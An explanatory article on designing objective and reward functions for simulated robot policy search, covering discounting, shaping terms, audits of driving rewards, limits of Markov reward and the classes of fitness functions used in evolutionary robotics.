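# Designing the objective function for robot policy search in simulation

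## What an objective function does in robot policy search

Robot policy search is the automatic search for a program, usually called a policy or controller, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers often write such programs by hand, but as Sigaud and Stulp (2018) point out in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, this works only for well-structured surroundings and well-specified tasks. In other cases, a computer can try out many policies and build on the ones that do well. To do this it needs an objective function, a rule that converts what the robot did into a number, because an optimiser cannot compare two gaits by whether they look like good walking.

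Most of what people know about writing objective functions for robots comes from two fields. Evolutionary robotics has bred controllers by selection and mutation since the 1990s, and its practitioners call the objective function's value fitness. Reinforcement learning builds that value from small rewards that accumulate while the robot moves. Designers in both fields are in much the same position. As *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) describes it, designers of autonomous robots know what task they want done but not how the robot will do it. The objective function has to identify success without specifying the motor commands that achieve it.

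### One simulated trial

A simulated legged robot might be given the task of walking forward at 0.4 metres per second. The simulator computes, in short time steps, how the robot's body moves under gravity, motor forces and contact with the ground. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) simulates a walking robot with 12 motors in steps of 1 millisecond. The policy acts 100 times a second. Each time, it takes in 48 numbers, including joint positions and velocities, the direction of gravity and the commanded speed, and outputs a target position for each motor. A trial lasts 16 seconds but ends early if the robot's trunk touches something with a force above 1 newton, which usually means the robot has fallen.

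A timed trial like this is called an episode. If this one runs to full length, the policy makes 1,600 decisions and the simulator computes 16,000 physics steps. The trajectory is the record of the episode's states and actions, written in papers as τ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, x_T), where x is a state and u is an action.

The objective function is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point in this process. In the open-source training framework *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), each control step applies the policy's commands, advances the physics, checks whether the episode should end, and then computes a reward from the resulting state. The designer can use almost anything the simulator tracks, such as the exact speed of the trunk or the force under each foot, even if a physical robot could measure it only badly.

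Simulation matters because policy search needs many trials. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) cites a jointed mannequin that needed about 100 hours of simulated time to learn to walk, and notes that the real world, unlike a simulation, cannot be sped up or run in parallel on a computer cluster. *Kamino* (2026) reports training a legged robot in 4,096 simulated worlds at once, in about three and a half hours on one graphics card. The drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the loss of performance when the policy moves to the physical robot.

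### The search loop

A policy usually has a fixed form, such as a neural network, with adjustable numbers called parameters, written as θ. Searching for a policy means searching for good values of θ. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes most learning algorithms as alternating between two steps. They use experience to estimate how good one or more policies are, then use the estimates to choose what to try next.

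In evolutionary robotics, the loop starts with a population of policies, usually random. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, divides each member's evaluation into four steps: translate its code into a controller (or a body), place the robot in its environment, let it act for a while, and compute a fitness value from what it did. The fitter members become parents. Random mutation and recombination of their parameters produce the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some member is good enough or the budget runs out.

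Reinforcement learning more often adjusts a single policy. The policy runs in many simulated copies of the world, and the algorithm changes θ so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. According to *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm of this type, is still a common baseline for legged robots.

In both procedures, the objective function contains the only notion of walking. For the legged robot, nothing else makes moving forward better than moving backward, or staying up better than falling over.

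### Scoring an episode and scoring a policy

The objective has two levels, and it helps to keep their symbols apart. G(τ) is the score of one trajectory. J(π) is the score of a policy π, and it is the expected value of G over the trajectories that the policy produces:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

J is an expectation because the same policy does not produce the same trajectory twice. Starting positions vary, designers add random pushes and sensor noise, and many policies choose their actions partly at random. Suppose one policy walks 6 metres in nine episodes out of ten and falls at once in the tenth, while another walks 5.5 metres every time. If G is distance, J is 5.4 metres for the erratic policy and 5.5 for the steady one, so the steady one ranks higher. A single episode of each would probably have put the erratic one first. The search cannot observe J directly, so it runs the same policy N times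 and averages the results, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a method built around a language model, still scores its policies this way.

The objective function J ranks policies for the search. If J is higher for policy A than for policy B, A counts as better in the search, even if a person watching the two robots would disagree. Knox and colleagues conclude that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

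Papers use different names for the same two quantities, which makes the literature harder to read. The table follows Knox and colleagues' comparison.

| Field | Score of one trajectory, G | Score of a policy, J | Better means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | expected return | higher |
| Evolutionary algorithms | no settled name | fitness | higher |
| Utility theory | utility | expected utility | higher |
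| Planning and control | cost | cost | lower |

The term "fitness" is slightly imprecise here, since it often means the average over the episodes actually run rather than the true expectation. Symbols can also mislead, since *PIPPS* (2019) uses G and J for sums of costs, which its algorithm tries to minimize.

### One score per policy, or a reward at every step

Evolutionary methods need only the final score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, show how little information that is. Their algorithm adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters, runs an episode with each altered policy, and receives one number Fᵢ from each. It then moves the parameters by

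θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where n is the number of altered policies, σ the size of the noise and α the step size. Directions in parameter space that came with high scores pull θ towards them. With 1,440 processors, exchanging little more than these single scores, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

The designer can therefore make G anything computable from the whole trajectory, such as the distance at the end, the lowest speed during the walk, or the height of the highest step. But some of the altered policies have to score better than others, or there is nothing to select. Salimans and colleagues try each noise vector together with its exact opposite, so if every policy gets the same score, the terms in the sum cancel and θ doesn't change. That can happen at the start, when every policy falls over immediately (the bootstrap problem), or late in the search.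 Nelson and colleagues describe fitness levelling off in later generations because differences between the controllers no longer affect their scores. The search also requires extra computation because, as *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it must run entire episodes to get each value of G.

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that computes a number rₜ for each time step from the state, the action and the next state. The return is the sum of these numbers. *Specializing Versatile Skill Libraries using Local Mixture of Experts* (2021) gives the usual argument for splitting episodes into steps, which is that it makes better use of the same data. However, the objective must then be written as a sum of per-step rewards. Distance walked is easy to write this way because it is the total of the displacements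 in each time step, but the robot's lowest speed during the walk can be included only if the state keeps a running record of it. For tasks like this, where a reward at every step is hard to define, *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives* (2022) recommends learning from whole episodes.

A summed reward can also favour the wrong behaviour when the reward for each step looks sensible. Velocity rewards for legged robots often have an exponential shape, highest when the actual speed v matches the command. For a commanded speed of 0.4 metres per second and a tolerance of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the reward per step is exp(−(0.4 − v)²/0.25). Walking at the commanded speed earns 1 per step and standing still earns about 0.53. Over a full episode of 1,600 steps, standing still earns 844, while a robot that walks perfectly for 8 seconds and then falls earns only 800,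 despite covering 3.2 metres. Narrowing the tolerance to 0.2 cuts the reward for standing still to about 0.02 per step, so the robot that walks earns a much higher total. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards and found them making this kind of mistake. The experts judged how good each action was in each state, while the algorithm optimises the cumulative total.

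Most reinforcement learning adds a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99 and 100 decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward eight seconds away counts for almost nothing. Measured from the start of the episode, the robot that walks and then falls now scores about 100 and the one that stands still about 53, reversing their order in the example, because the fall is too far ahead to matter. At 50 decisions a second, the same γ would take twice as long in real time to discount a reward by the same amount. The discount factor and the control rate are therefore part of the objective, although papers tend to list them as algorithm settings.

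If the only reward comes on reaching a goal, an undiscounted sum gives no incentive to get there quickly, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes. Discounting, which means setting γ below 1, provides that incentive and generally makes training with neural networks steadier. Salimans and colleagues, whose own method needs no discounting, explain part of the steadiness. The noise in the estimated direction of improvement grows with the number of steps, and discounting reduces the effective number, but it introduces a bias when actions have long-lasting effects. The bias can be severe: *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) constructs a small problem in which the policy with the highest discounted return has the lowest total return. Researchers also usually report the undiscounted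 total, which differs from what most agents optimise, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes.

### Task metric, proxy and shaping term

A formula for a walking robot often mixes three things that have different jobs.

The task metric is the measure the designer would use to judge the finished robot. For the legged robot it might be the average gap between commanded and actual speed over the 16 seconds, with any fall counting as failure. Booth and colleagues point out that a metric that matches the task exactly is often sparse (for example, 1 for success and 0 for anything else) and hard to learn from. Designers then replace it, mostly by trial and error, with a function that gives a number at every step.

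A proxy is a measurable quantity that the search optimises in place of what the designer wants. The exponential velocity reward, for example, normally rises when the robot walks better, but as the arithmetic above showed, it can be higher for a motionless robot than for one that covers ground.

A shaping term guides the search rather than measuring success. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) prints the full reward table for a four-legged robot, which includes terms for matching the commanded speed and also for how long each foot stays in the air, how high it lifts and how well the legs keep to a gait. The gait term has a weight of 10 and the forward-speed term a weight of 5, but the terms differ in scale, so the weights alone do not show which matters more. Foot clearance is not a goal in itself, and the evaluation on the real robot instead compares measured with commanded speed and tests the response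 to pushes.

The same table has small penalties on motor torque and joint speed, which are harder to classify. They belong to the task metric if the designer cares about battery life and wear, but they are shaping if they are only there to steer learning away from violent motions. The formula is the same either way, so only the designer's intention separates the two cases. Doncieux (2014), in *evo to devo*, distinguishes goal refiners, which add a requirement and so change which policy is best, from process helpers, which make the search more efficient without changing the best policy. A term meant as a helper can easily turn out to be a refiner. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* identifies a form of added reward that is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but a designer has to choose that form deliberately.

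Authors often leave the line undrawn. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and confidently judged that 13 of them contained shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, while conceding that the classification is subjective when authors do not discuss it. They recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both totals. (The phrase "fitness shaping" usually means redesigning the objective to guide the search, as here, but in evolution strategies it also means replacing raw scores with values based on their rank before each update, which Salimans and colleagues do to limit the influence of outliers.)

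Training software now makes it easy to separate the reward from other measures of performance. The framework of Zakka and colleagues has one component that adds up the weighted reward terms and another that logs success rates and tracking errors outside the reward. The two often agree. In the quadruped experiments of *Chrono-Gymnasium* (2026), for example, the velocity errors were consistent with the trend in reward. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) shows a case where a plausible measure misses a failure. A simulated humanoid trained with a standard example method was commanded to walk at 0.625 metres per second, but it kept its balance and stayed where it was. The same paper plots the number of robots left standing over the course of training, a measure that would have counted this humanoid as a success. The example comes from a comparison meant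 to promote a rival method, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

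## Deciding what counts as success before writing a formula

The designer decides whether a humanoid that stands still counts as a success, and such decisions are hard even before optimisation begins.

Knox and colleagues describe four difficulties in defining success for self-driving cars, and note that they apply to many other physical tasks. A drive has many attributes that matter, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must find a measure for each and combine them into one number. The people affected, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road, weigh these attributes differently, and how much each interest should count varies with the vehicle and the region.

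The third difficulty is that designers have no rigorous way to judge a candidate objective function. They train a policy, watch it, and guess how the function contributed to any behaviour they dislike. The last difficulty is that much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, which tempts designers to add rewards for behaviour that looks helpful along the way.

### Qualities with no agreed measure

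Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) observe in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that in evolutionary robotics, too, there is often no definite, measurable way to express how the robot should move or what it should bring about.

Knox and colleagues tried to write measures for three driving attributes and found problems with all of them. For progress, they started with the fraction of the route completed. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. They would much rather use the second car, since it never strands them. A better measure would depend on what the passenger could do at the place where the car stops, information the car rarely has.

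Breaking the law leads to fines, lost time and perhaps prison, which have no common unit. Passenger experience is even harder to define. A driver who brakes late but safely can frighten a passenger, and a collision count won't show this. Surveys could capture it, but they rely on self-report and may be too disruptive to run on every trip, so Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether passengers use the service again.

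Money could serve as a common unit for comparing outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues did not know of any driving reward built this way.

### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

People find it hard to score trajectories consistently, but they can often say which of two is better. Knox builds a procedure on this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The designer lists the smallest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, then finds a per-step version of each that adds up to the right total (e.g. a reward of −1 per step adds up to minus the time taken). The designer then combines these in a simple formula, adjusts its parameters until it ranks outcomes as a person would, and evaluates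 the result. Knox presents this as a sketch because the field has no validated best practice.

The walking robot from the previous section shows how the ranking step works. Its reward per step is exp(−(0.4 − v)²/w²), where w is the tolerance, and a full episode has 1,600 steps. The table gives the return of four trajectories at three tolerances.

| Trajectory | w = 0.5 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
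| Walks at 0.4 m/s for 16 seconds | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Walks at 0.2 m/s for 16 seconds | 1,363 | 1,026 | 589 |
| Walks at 0.4 m/s for 8 seconds, then falls | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Stands still for 16 seconds | 844 | 270 | 29 |

The designer has to decide how to rank falls before choosing a tolerance. If a fall would break the robot, it should rank last, and only the widest tolerance gives that order. If the floor is padded, the designer might prefer half a walk to none, and only the middle tolerance fits that preference. The narrowest tolerance ranks a fall above a slow, steady walk, which the designer probably doesn't want in either case.

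Four trajectories are also a small sample. At the widest tolerance, a robot that falls after 9 seconds instead of 8 scores 900 and outscores the one standing still. A designer who cares about falls would do better to score falls directly.

Knox and colleagues applied this check to published driving rewards. From 19 publications they chose 10 to examine closely, and 9 of those gave enough information to compare two trajectories: driving well until a crash halfway to the destination, and leaving the car parked. They presumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. Their estimates for four of the nine were:

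| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The city reward adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. The reward for driving 500 metres therefore outweighs the penalty for any crash.

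These estimates leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would not correct the order for the city reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps a second and a steady speed of 60 km/h, the drive that crashes still scores about 160 points and the parked car scores zero. A wrong order shows that a function has a flaw, but not, by itself, how much damage the flaw does.

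Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by return. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree, X₀ pairs tie only under the reward and Y₀ tie only for the person, the score is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

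The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The city reward ranks arriving above both parking and crashing, as a sensible person would, but reverses the order of parking and crashing, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Several earlier measures needed a known correct reward for comparison, which a designer seldom has. In a study with 11 practitioners, seeing the score raised their success at picking rewards that trained good policies by 41 per cent, compared with seeing only the reward functions.

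That study asked people to choose between finished reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. All 11 saw the return of each trajectory in 15 pairs that an expert had ranked, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

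The groups were very small, and the expert was one of the paper's authors. The control group's average and standard error are both 0.20. With five people, that means roughly that one reward worked almost every time and the other four hardly ever did. One more successful reward in that group would have made the gap much smaller. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

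### How much risk the function accepts

An objective function can rank trajectories correctly and still reward too much risk. In an example from Knox, arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten and arrives on the other nine has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the search will rank it above leaving the car parked.

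The accepted risk is easy to calculate. Let arriving score 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −c. If the car crashes with probability q, the expected score of driving is (1 − q) − qc. This equals the score for parking when

q = 1/(1 + c)

With c = 9, driving and parking score equally at one crash in ten trips, and driving scores higher at any lower crash rate. A designer who would accept only one crash in a million trips needs c = 999,999. Any three scores that rank arriving above parking and parking above crashing can be converted to this form, with c equal to the gap between parking and crashing divided by the gap between arriving and parking. In Knox's example, c = 5, so driving and parking score equally at one crash in six trips.

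The intersection reward in the table gives −10 for a collision, +1 for arriving and −0.01 per step, so a car that stays parked until the 20-second limit loses a full point. With the step penalty included, c = 9.1/1.8, or about 5.1. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked until the car crashes on roughly one trip in six. The collision and arrival terms alone would suggest about one in eleven. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so Knox and colleagues put the threshold at 0.11 kilometres per collision.

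Under the only other reward that passed the order check, driving still beats parking with a collision about every kilometre. The remaining seven have no threshold to calculate because crashing halfway already scores higher than parking. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far 16- and 17-year-old Americans drive per collision when legally drunk. None of the nine rewards set a stricter safety standard than that, and even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable. The comparison is rough because it uses police-reported collisions and assumed trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards was written for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for such errors.

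A low threshold doesn't mean the trained car will crash that often. If the policy can avoid crashes without giving up reward elsewhere, doing so still raises its return. The threshold matters when driving safely lowers reward elsewhere, for instance when the car has to wait for a gap in traffic.

One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that a policy that still drives badly will score higher by staying parked, and so will learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a competent policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The acceptable risk is part of the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

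### Missing and redundant attributes

If an objective function leaves out an outcome, that outcome doesn't affect the score. A car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly, because the score doesn't account for passenger comfort. Knox and colleagues compared 10 driving rewards with their own list of attributes and judged that all 10 lacked at least one. The attributes included most often were time, collisions and progress. The finding that all 10 were incomplete is less certain than the one about crashes, because it depends on their list and on how broadly one interprets each reward term. For example, a penalty on acceleration partly covers both passenger comfort and fuel use.

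A function can also count the same outcome twice. Suppose it has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, and both include damage to the car. The designer may then penalise that damage more than intended, and the effects of changing either weight will be hard to predict. The designer can't simply delete one penalty, because only the collision term covers injured people and only the repair term covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the terms so that each outcome appears once.

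They treat redundancy as a warning but a missing attribute as a definite fault. One of the surveyed rewards is mildly redundant. It deducts points at every step for distance from a planned path, then deducts another point and ends the episode when the car is more than 2 metres from that path.

Their other checks concern shaping, loopholes and trial-and-error tuning, which come up later in the design process.

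### Termination, time steps and discounting

The same reward formula can define different tasks, depending on when episodes end, how long a time step lasts and how much later rewards count. Only 1 of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave all of this along with the reward. They had to get the missing details by writing to the papers' authors.

In the intersection reward, changing these settings changes the accepted crash risk even if the collision penalty stays the same. The time limit was 20 seconds when the car had a clear view and 60 seconds when something blocked it. If a successful crossing takes 4 seconds in both cases, the longer limit lowers the score for staying parked from −1 to −3 and raises the accepted risk from one crash in six trips to about one in three. If the designer instead keeps the 20-second limit and the time penalty of 0.01 per step but halves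 the time step from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds, the penalty per second of waiting doubles and the accepted risk rises to about one crash in four trips.

Early termination also makes the sign of the reward important. Suppose a walking robot's penalties for effort outweigh its other rewards, so that it earns −0.1 per step. Staying up for 1,600 steps scores −160 and falling after 50 steps scores −5, so falling is the better strategy. Adding 0.2 to every step reverses the order by changing the scores to 160 and 5. If every episode had the same length, adding a constant to each step wouldn't affect the order.

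The learning algorithm also needs a record of why each episode stopped. After a fall, the robot can receive no further reward, so Knox advises giving the final state a value of zero. If the episode stopped only because of a time limit set to keep training manageable, the robot could have kept walking, and Knox advises counting the final state's estimated future value.

He also distinguishes two discount factors that papers often treat as one. One is part of the task definition and determines which policy is best, while the other is only a setting of the learning algorithm. For tasks with a natural end, he recommends no discounting in the task definition, whatever discount the algorithm uses.

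Discounting can reverse which behaviour scores better, as it did for the walking robot, so the designer needs to know how quickly the task's discount factor shrinks future rewards. Knox expresses this in seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward counts for a tenth of its value if it is 2.2 seconds away at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds away at 0.99 or nearly four minutes away at 0.999.

### What a reward at every step cannot express

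The usual per-step reward can't express some tasks, even when the designer knows exactly what success is. Researchers call it a Markov reward because it depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

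A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows why. A two-armed robot visits station 1 and then station 2, using one arm at each. To share the wear, it must use different arms at the two stations, in either order. The state records only which station the robot is at. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for using the left and right arms at station 1, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at station 2. Both acceptable policies must score higher than both unacceptable ones, so L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂ must each exceed L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. But the two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable totals, so no choice of rewards can meet this requirement. Discounting the rewards at station 2 doesn't help, since it shrinks L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

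The designer can fix this by adding the arm used at station 1 to the state and rewarding the robot for using a different arm at station 2. A fitness function computed over the whole episode doesn't need the added state, because it can give 1 point if the arms differ.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It requires a finite environment that the designer knows exactly, so it does not apply directly to a legged robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. In tests on small random environments, under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the sets of acceptable policies. The share of such sets tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works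 in all of them, which matters for designers who train one policy across many simulated variations.

The wider claim behind these results is the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. The designer's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

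- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two outcomes, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee a score for whole histories. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to guarantee a Markov reward. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. The value of t followed by a history h must then be r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step and u(h) is the value of h. The two-armed robot breaks this condition because the better arm to use at station 2 is whichever one it didn't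 use at station 1.

A goal that penalises variation in the total reward can violate the fifth condition too, since the best next action may depend on how much reward the robot has already collected. Including that amount in the state solves the problem.

Hard limits create a problem that adding memory to the state will not fix. Suppose the designer wants the fastest walk in which at most 1 per cent of episodes end in a fall. Policy A walks at 0.5 metres per second and falls in 1 per cent of episodes, while policy B walks at 1 metre per second and falls in 2 per cent, so the designer must choose A. If each policy is mixed half and half with a third that walks at 0.4 metres per second and never falls, both mixtures are within the limit and the designer prefers the one containing B because it is faster. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options in the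 same proportion with the same third option should not change which is preferred.

A designer with such a goal can keep the limit separate from the reward, or use several rewards without adding them up. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of separate Markov rewards that characterises it. The paper gives no algorithm for checking whether a particular set of policies meets its conditions.

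## Choosing how much of the solution to build into the function

Once a designer knows which outcomes should rank higher, the function can score those outcomes directly or score the behaviour that should lead to them. For obstacle avoidance, it could count collisions or reward turning when a front sensor detects something close. Nelson and colleagues call the first kind of measure an aggregate term and the second a behavioural term. They point out that a robot rewarded for turning learns to turn when its front sensors respond, not to avoid obstacles as such. Turning keeps it clear of obstacles only if the designer was right about how to avoid them.

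Scoring how the robot behaves usually makes it possible to improve on even a random policy. If the function scores only the result, every early policy may fail to achieve it (the bootstrap problem). But scoring behavior requires the designer to know part of the solution beforehand, and the search may never find a different solution.

### Seven classes of fitness function

Nelson and colleagues reviewed evolutionary robotics experiments, most of which used physical robots at some stage, and sorted their fitness functions by how much prior knowledge of the solution each contained.

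| Class | Prior knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Reproduce the motor commands that a human operator gave for the same sensor readings |
| Behavioural | High | Count a legged robot's strides, with penalties for overloaded motors, tilting and scraping its belly |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Score moving away from the far wall, then approaching a target, then approaching a triangle while avoiding a rectangle |
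| Tailored | Moderate | Give full marks for herding another robot into a goal area in time, and part marks for getting it close |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Score how quickly a robot carries a peg out of an arena, starting with the peg already in its gripper and later making it search |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Score a prey robot for how long it escapes and a predator for how soon it makes contact |
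| Aggregate | Very low | Measure how far a robot has moved a ball |

Training data builds in the most of the solution, because a good data set has to cover everything that matters in the task. A designer who knows enough to build such a data set could often write the controller by hand. The two incremental classes make the task harder in stages, one by changing the function and the other by changing the robot's surroundings.

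Tailored functions measure at least one thing the robot has achieved, and often how it behaves as well. Most reward tables for legged robots would belong here, since they combine speed tracking with terms for foot clearance and gait. Some of the knowledge in a tailored function is easy to overlook. For example, scoring a robot on how close it gets to a light it has to reach assumes that closer is better. In a building with walls and corridors, the robot may have to move away from the light first.

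The order of the classes is only approximate, and a function's class depends on how the designer defines the task. In one experiment, the objective function was the average speed of a small robotic blimp flying around a room. This function is aggregate if the task is to keep moving, but if the task is to avoid walls, it measures success only indirectly, because the blimp slows down when it hits one. Designers also build knowledge into the choice of sensors, the layout of the arena and the starting conditions, which are not part of the classification.

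### The Khepera function

Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada's 1996 obstacle-avoidance experiment, one of those Nelson and colleagues review, used a behavioural function short enough to work through by hand. The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled machine 5 centimetres across with infrared proximity sensors, and it drove around a maze-like arena with a single closed loop. At each step it scored

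f = mean(v_L, v_R) × (1 − √|v_L − v_R|) × (1 − s)

where v_L and v_R are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest proximity reading. With all three scaled from 0 to 1, these are the scores for four kinds of conduct:

| Conduct | v_L | v_R | s | Score | Score with one factor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight in the open | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | |
| Curving in the open | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.79 without straightness |
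| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 without speed |
| Pushing against a wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 without proximity |

Without the speed factor, the robot could avoid collisions by standing still and still score well. The function needs the proximity factor because it measures how fast the wheels turn, and they can keep turning while the robot is stuck against a wall. Without the straightness factor, a robot could circle in an open patch for the whole trial, scoring 0.79 per step, not far below the 0.90 for driving straight, and never learn to deal with walls.

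The square root makes the straightness factor strict. A difference in wheel speed of 0.01 lowers the score by 10 per cent. Of two later experiments on the same kind of robot, one used the plain difference and the other used the squared difference. With wheel speeds of 1 and 0.75, these give scores of 0.59 and 0.74, compared with 0.39 for the square root. The plain-difference experiment also divided the score by the number of rules in the controller, which the 0.59 leaves out. All three teams reported controllers that worked on the physical robot, so success at the task evidently didn't depend on the exact shape of the penalty.

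Floreano and Mondada tested every controller on the physical robot. After about 50 generations, the best one could travel around the looped arena indefinitely without hitting a wall or getting stuck in a corner. The function had no term for progress around the loop. The robot followed the loop because that was how it could keep driving fast and fairly straight without coming close to a wall.

In a second experiment, the robot had a simulated battery that ran down and a charging place marked by a light. The function dropped the straightness factor:

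f = mean(v_L, v_R) × (1 − s)

The likely reason is that rewarding straightness would have worked against the new task. A robot that needs to recharge has to turn towards the light, and the old function more than halved its score for even a gentle curve. The battery also made the straightness factor less necessary, since a robot circling in the open would score 0.79 per step only until the charge ran out.

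The new function contains less of the solution than the earlier one and includes neither the battery nor the light. A robot that recharges can keep moving, so it scores more over a long trial. Floreano and Mondada built more of the solution into the arena, where they put the charging place beside a wall. The proximity reading is high there, so the robot also had to leave once it had recharged. The population of 100 controllers evolved this behavior in 240 generations.

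Another experiment in the survey shows how much can depend on things outside the function. Its function measured only the difference between the wheel speeds, which the search minimised. A motionless robot would get a perfect score, yet after 160 generations the controllers drove around and avoided obstacles. Something outside the function, perhaps the structure of the controllers, must have kept the robots moving.

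### Scoring robots against each other

With competitive selection, the designer doesn't have to define good play. In the predator and prey experiment from the table, a trial lasted at most T steps. If the robots touched at step t, the prey scored t/T and the predator scored 1 − t/T. These formulas never changed, but each robot's task became harder as its opponent improved.

The drawback is that each robot's score depends on its opponent. A prey robot may score 0.8 because it is good at escaping or because the predator is slow. The experiment ran two populations of 100 controllers for 100 generations. Both reached basic competence after about 25 generations, and then their performance rose and fell in cycles. Hall-of-fame selection reduced the cycling somewhat by keeping earlier champions as opponents, so that a population couldn't do well by beating only its current rivals.

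Competition can also take place within one population. In a team game that Nelson and colleagues describe, robots searched a maze for the other team's goal object, and each controller's fitness was

F = 1.5 × wins − 0.5 × draws − losses

A game with a winner adds 0.5 to the population's total score (1.5 for the winner and −1 for the loser), while a draw subtracts 1. The population's average score therefore depends only on how many games end in a win, so it doesn't measure whether the teams are playing better than they did 100 generations earlier.

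To find that out, the designer needs a fixed opponent. Nelson (2003), in *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved neural networks with about 5,000 weights to play Capture the Flag and tested them against hand-written controllers in competitions of 240 games. The evolved networks could win a modest majority of these games. Results against the hand-written controllers served as the task metric, separate from the score used to guide the search.

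The survey rates competitive selection from very low to moderate in prior knowledge. A rule that counts only wins contains very little prior knowledge, but the team game also used distance travelled as a fallback score in generations when no controller won a game.

### Fitness space

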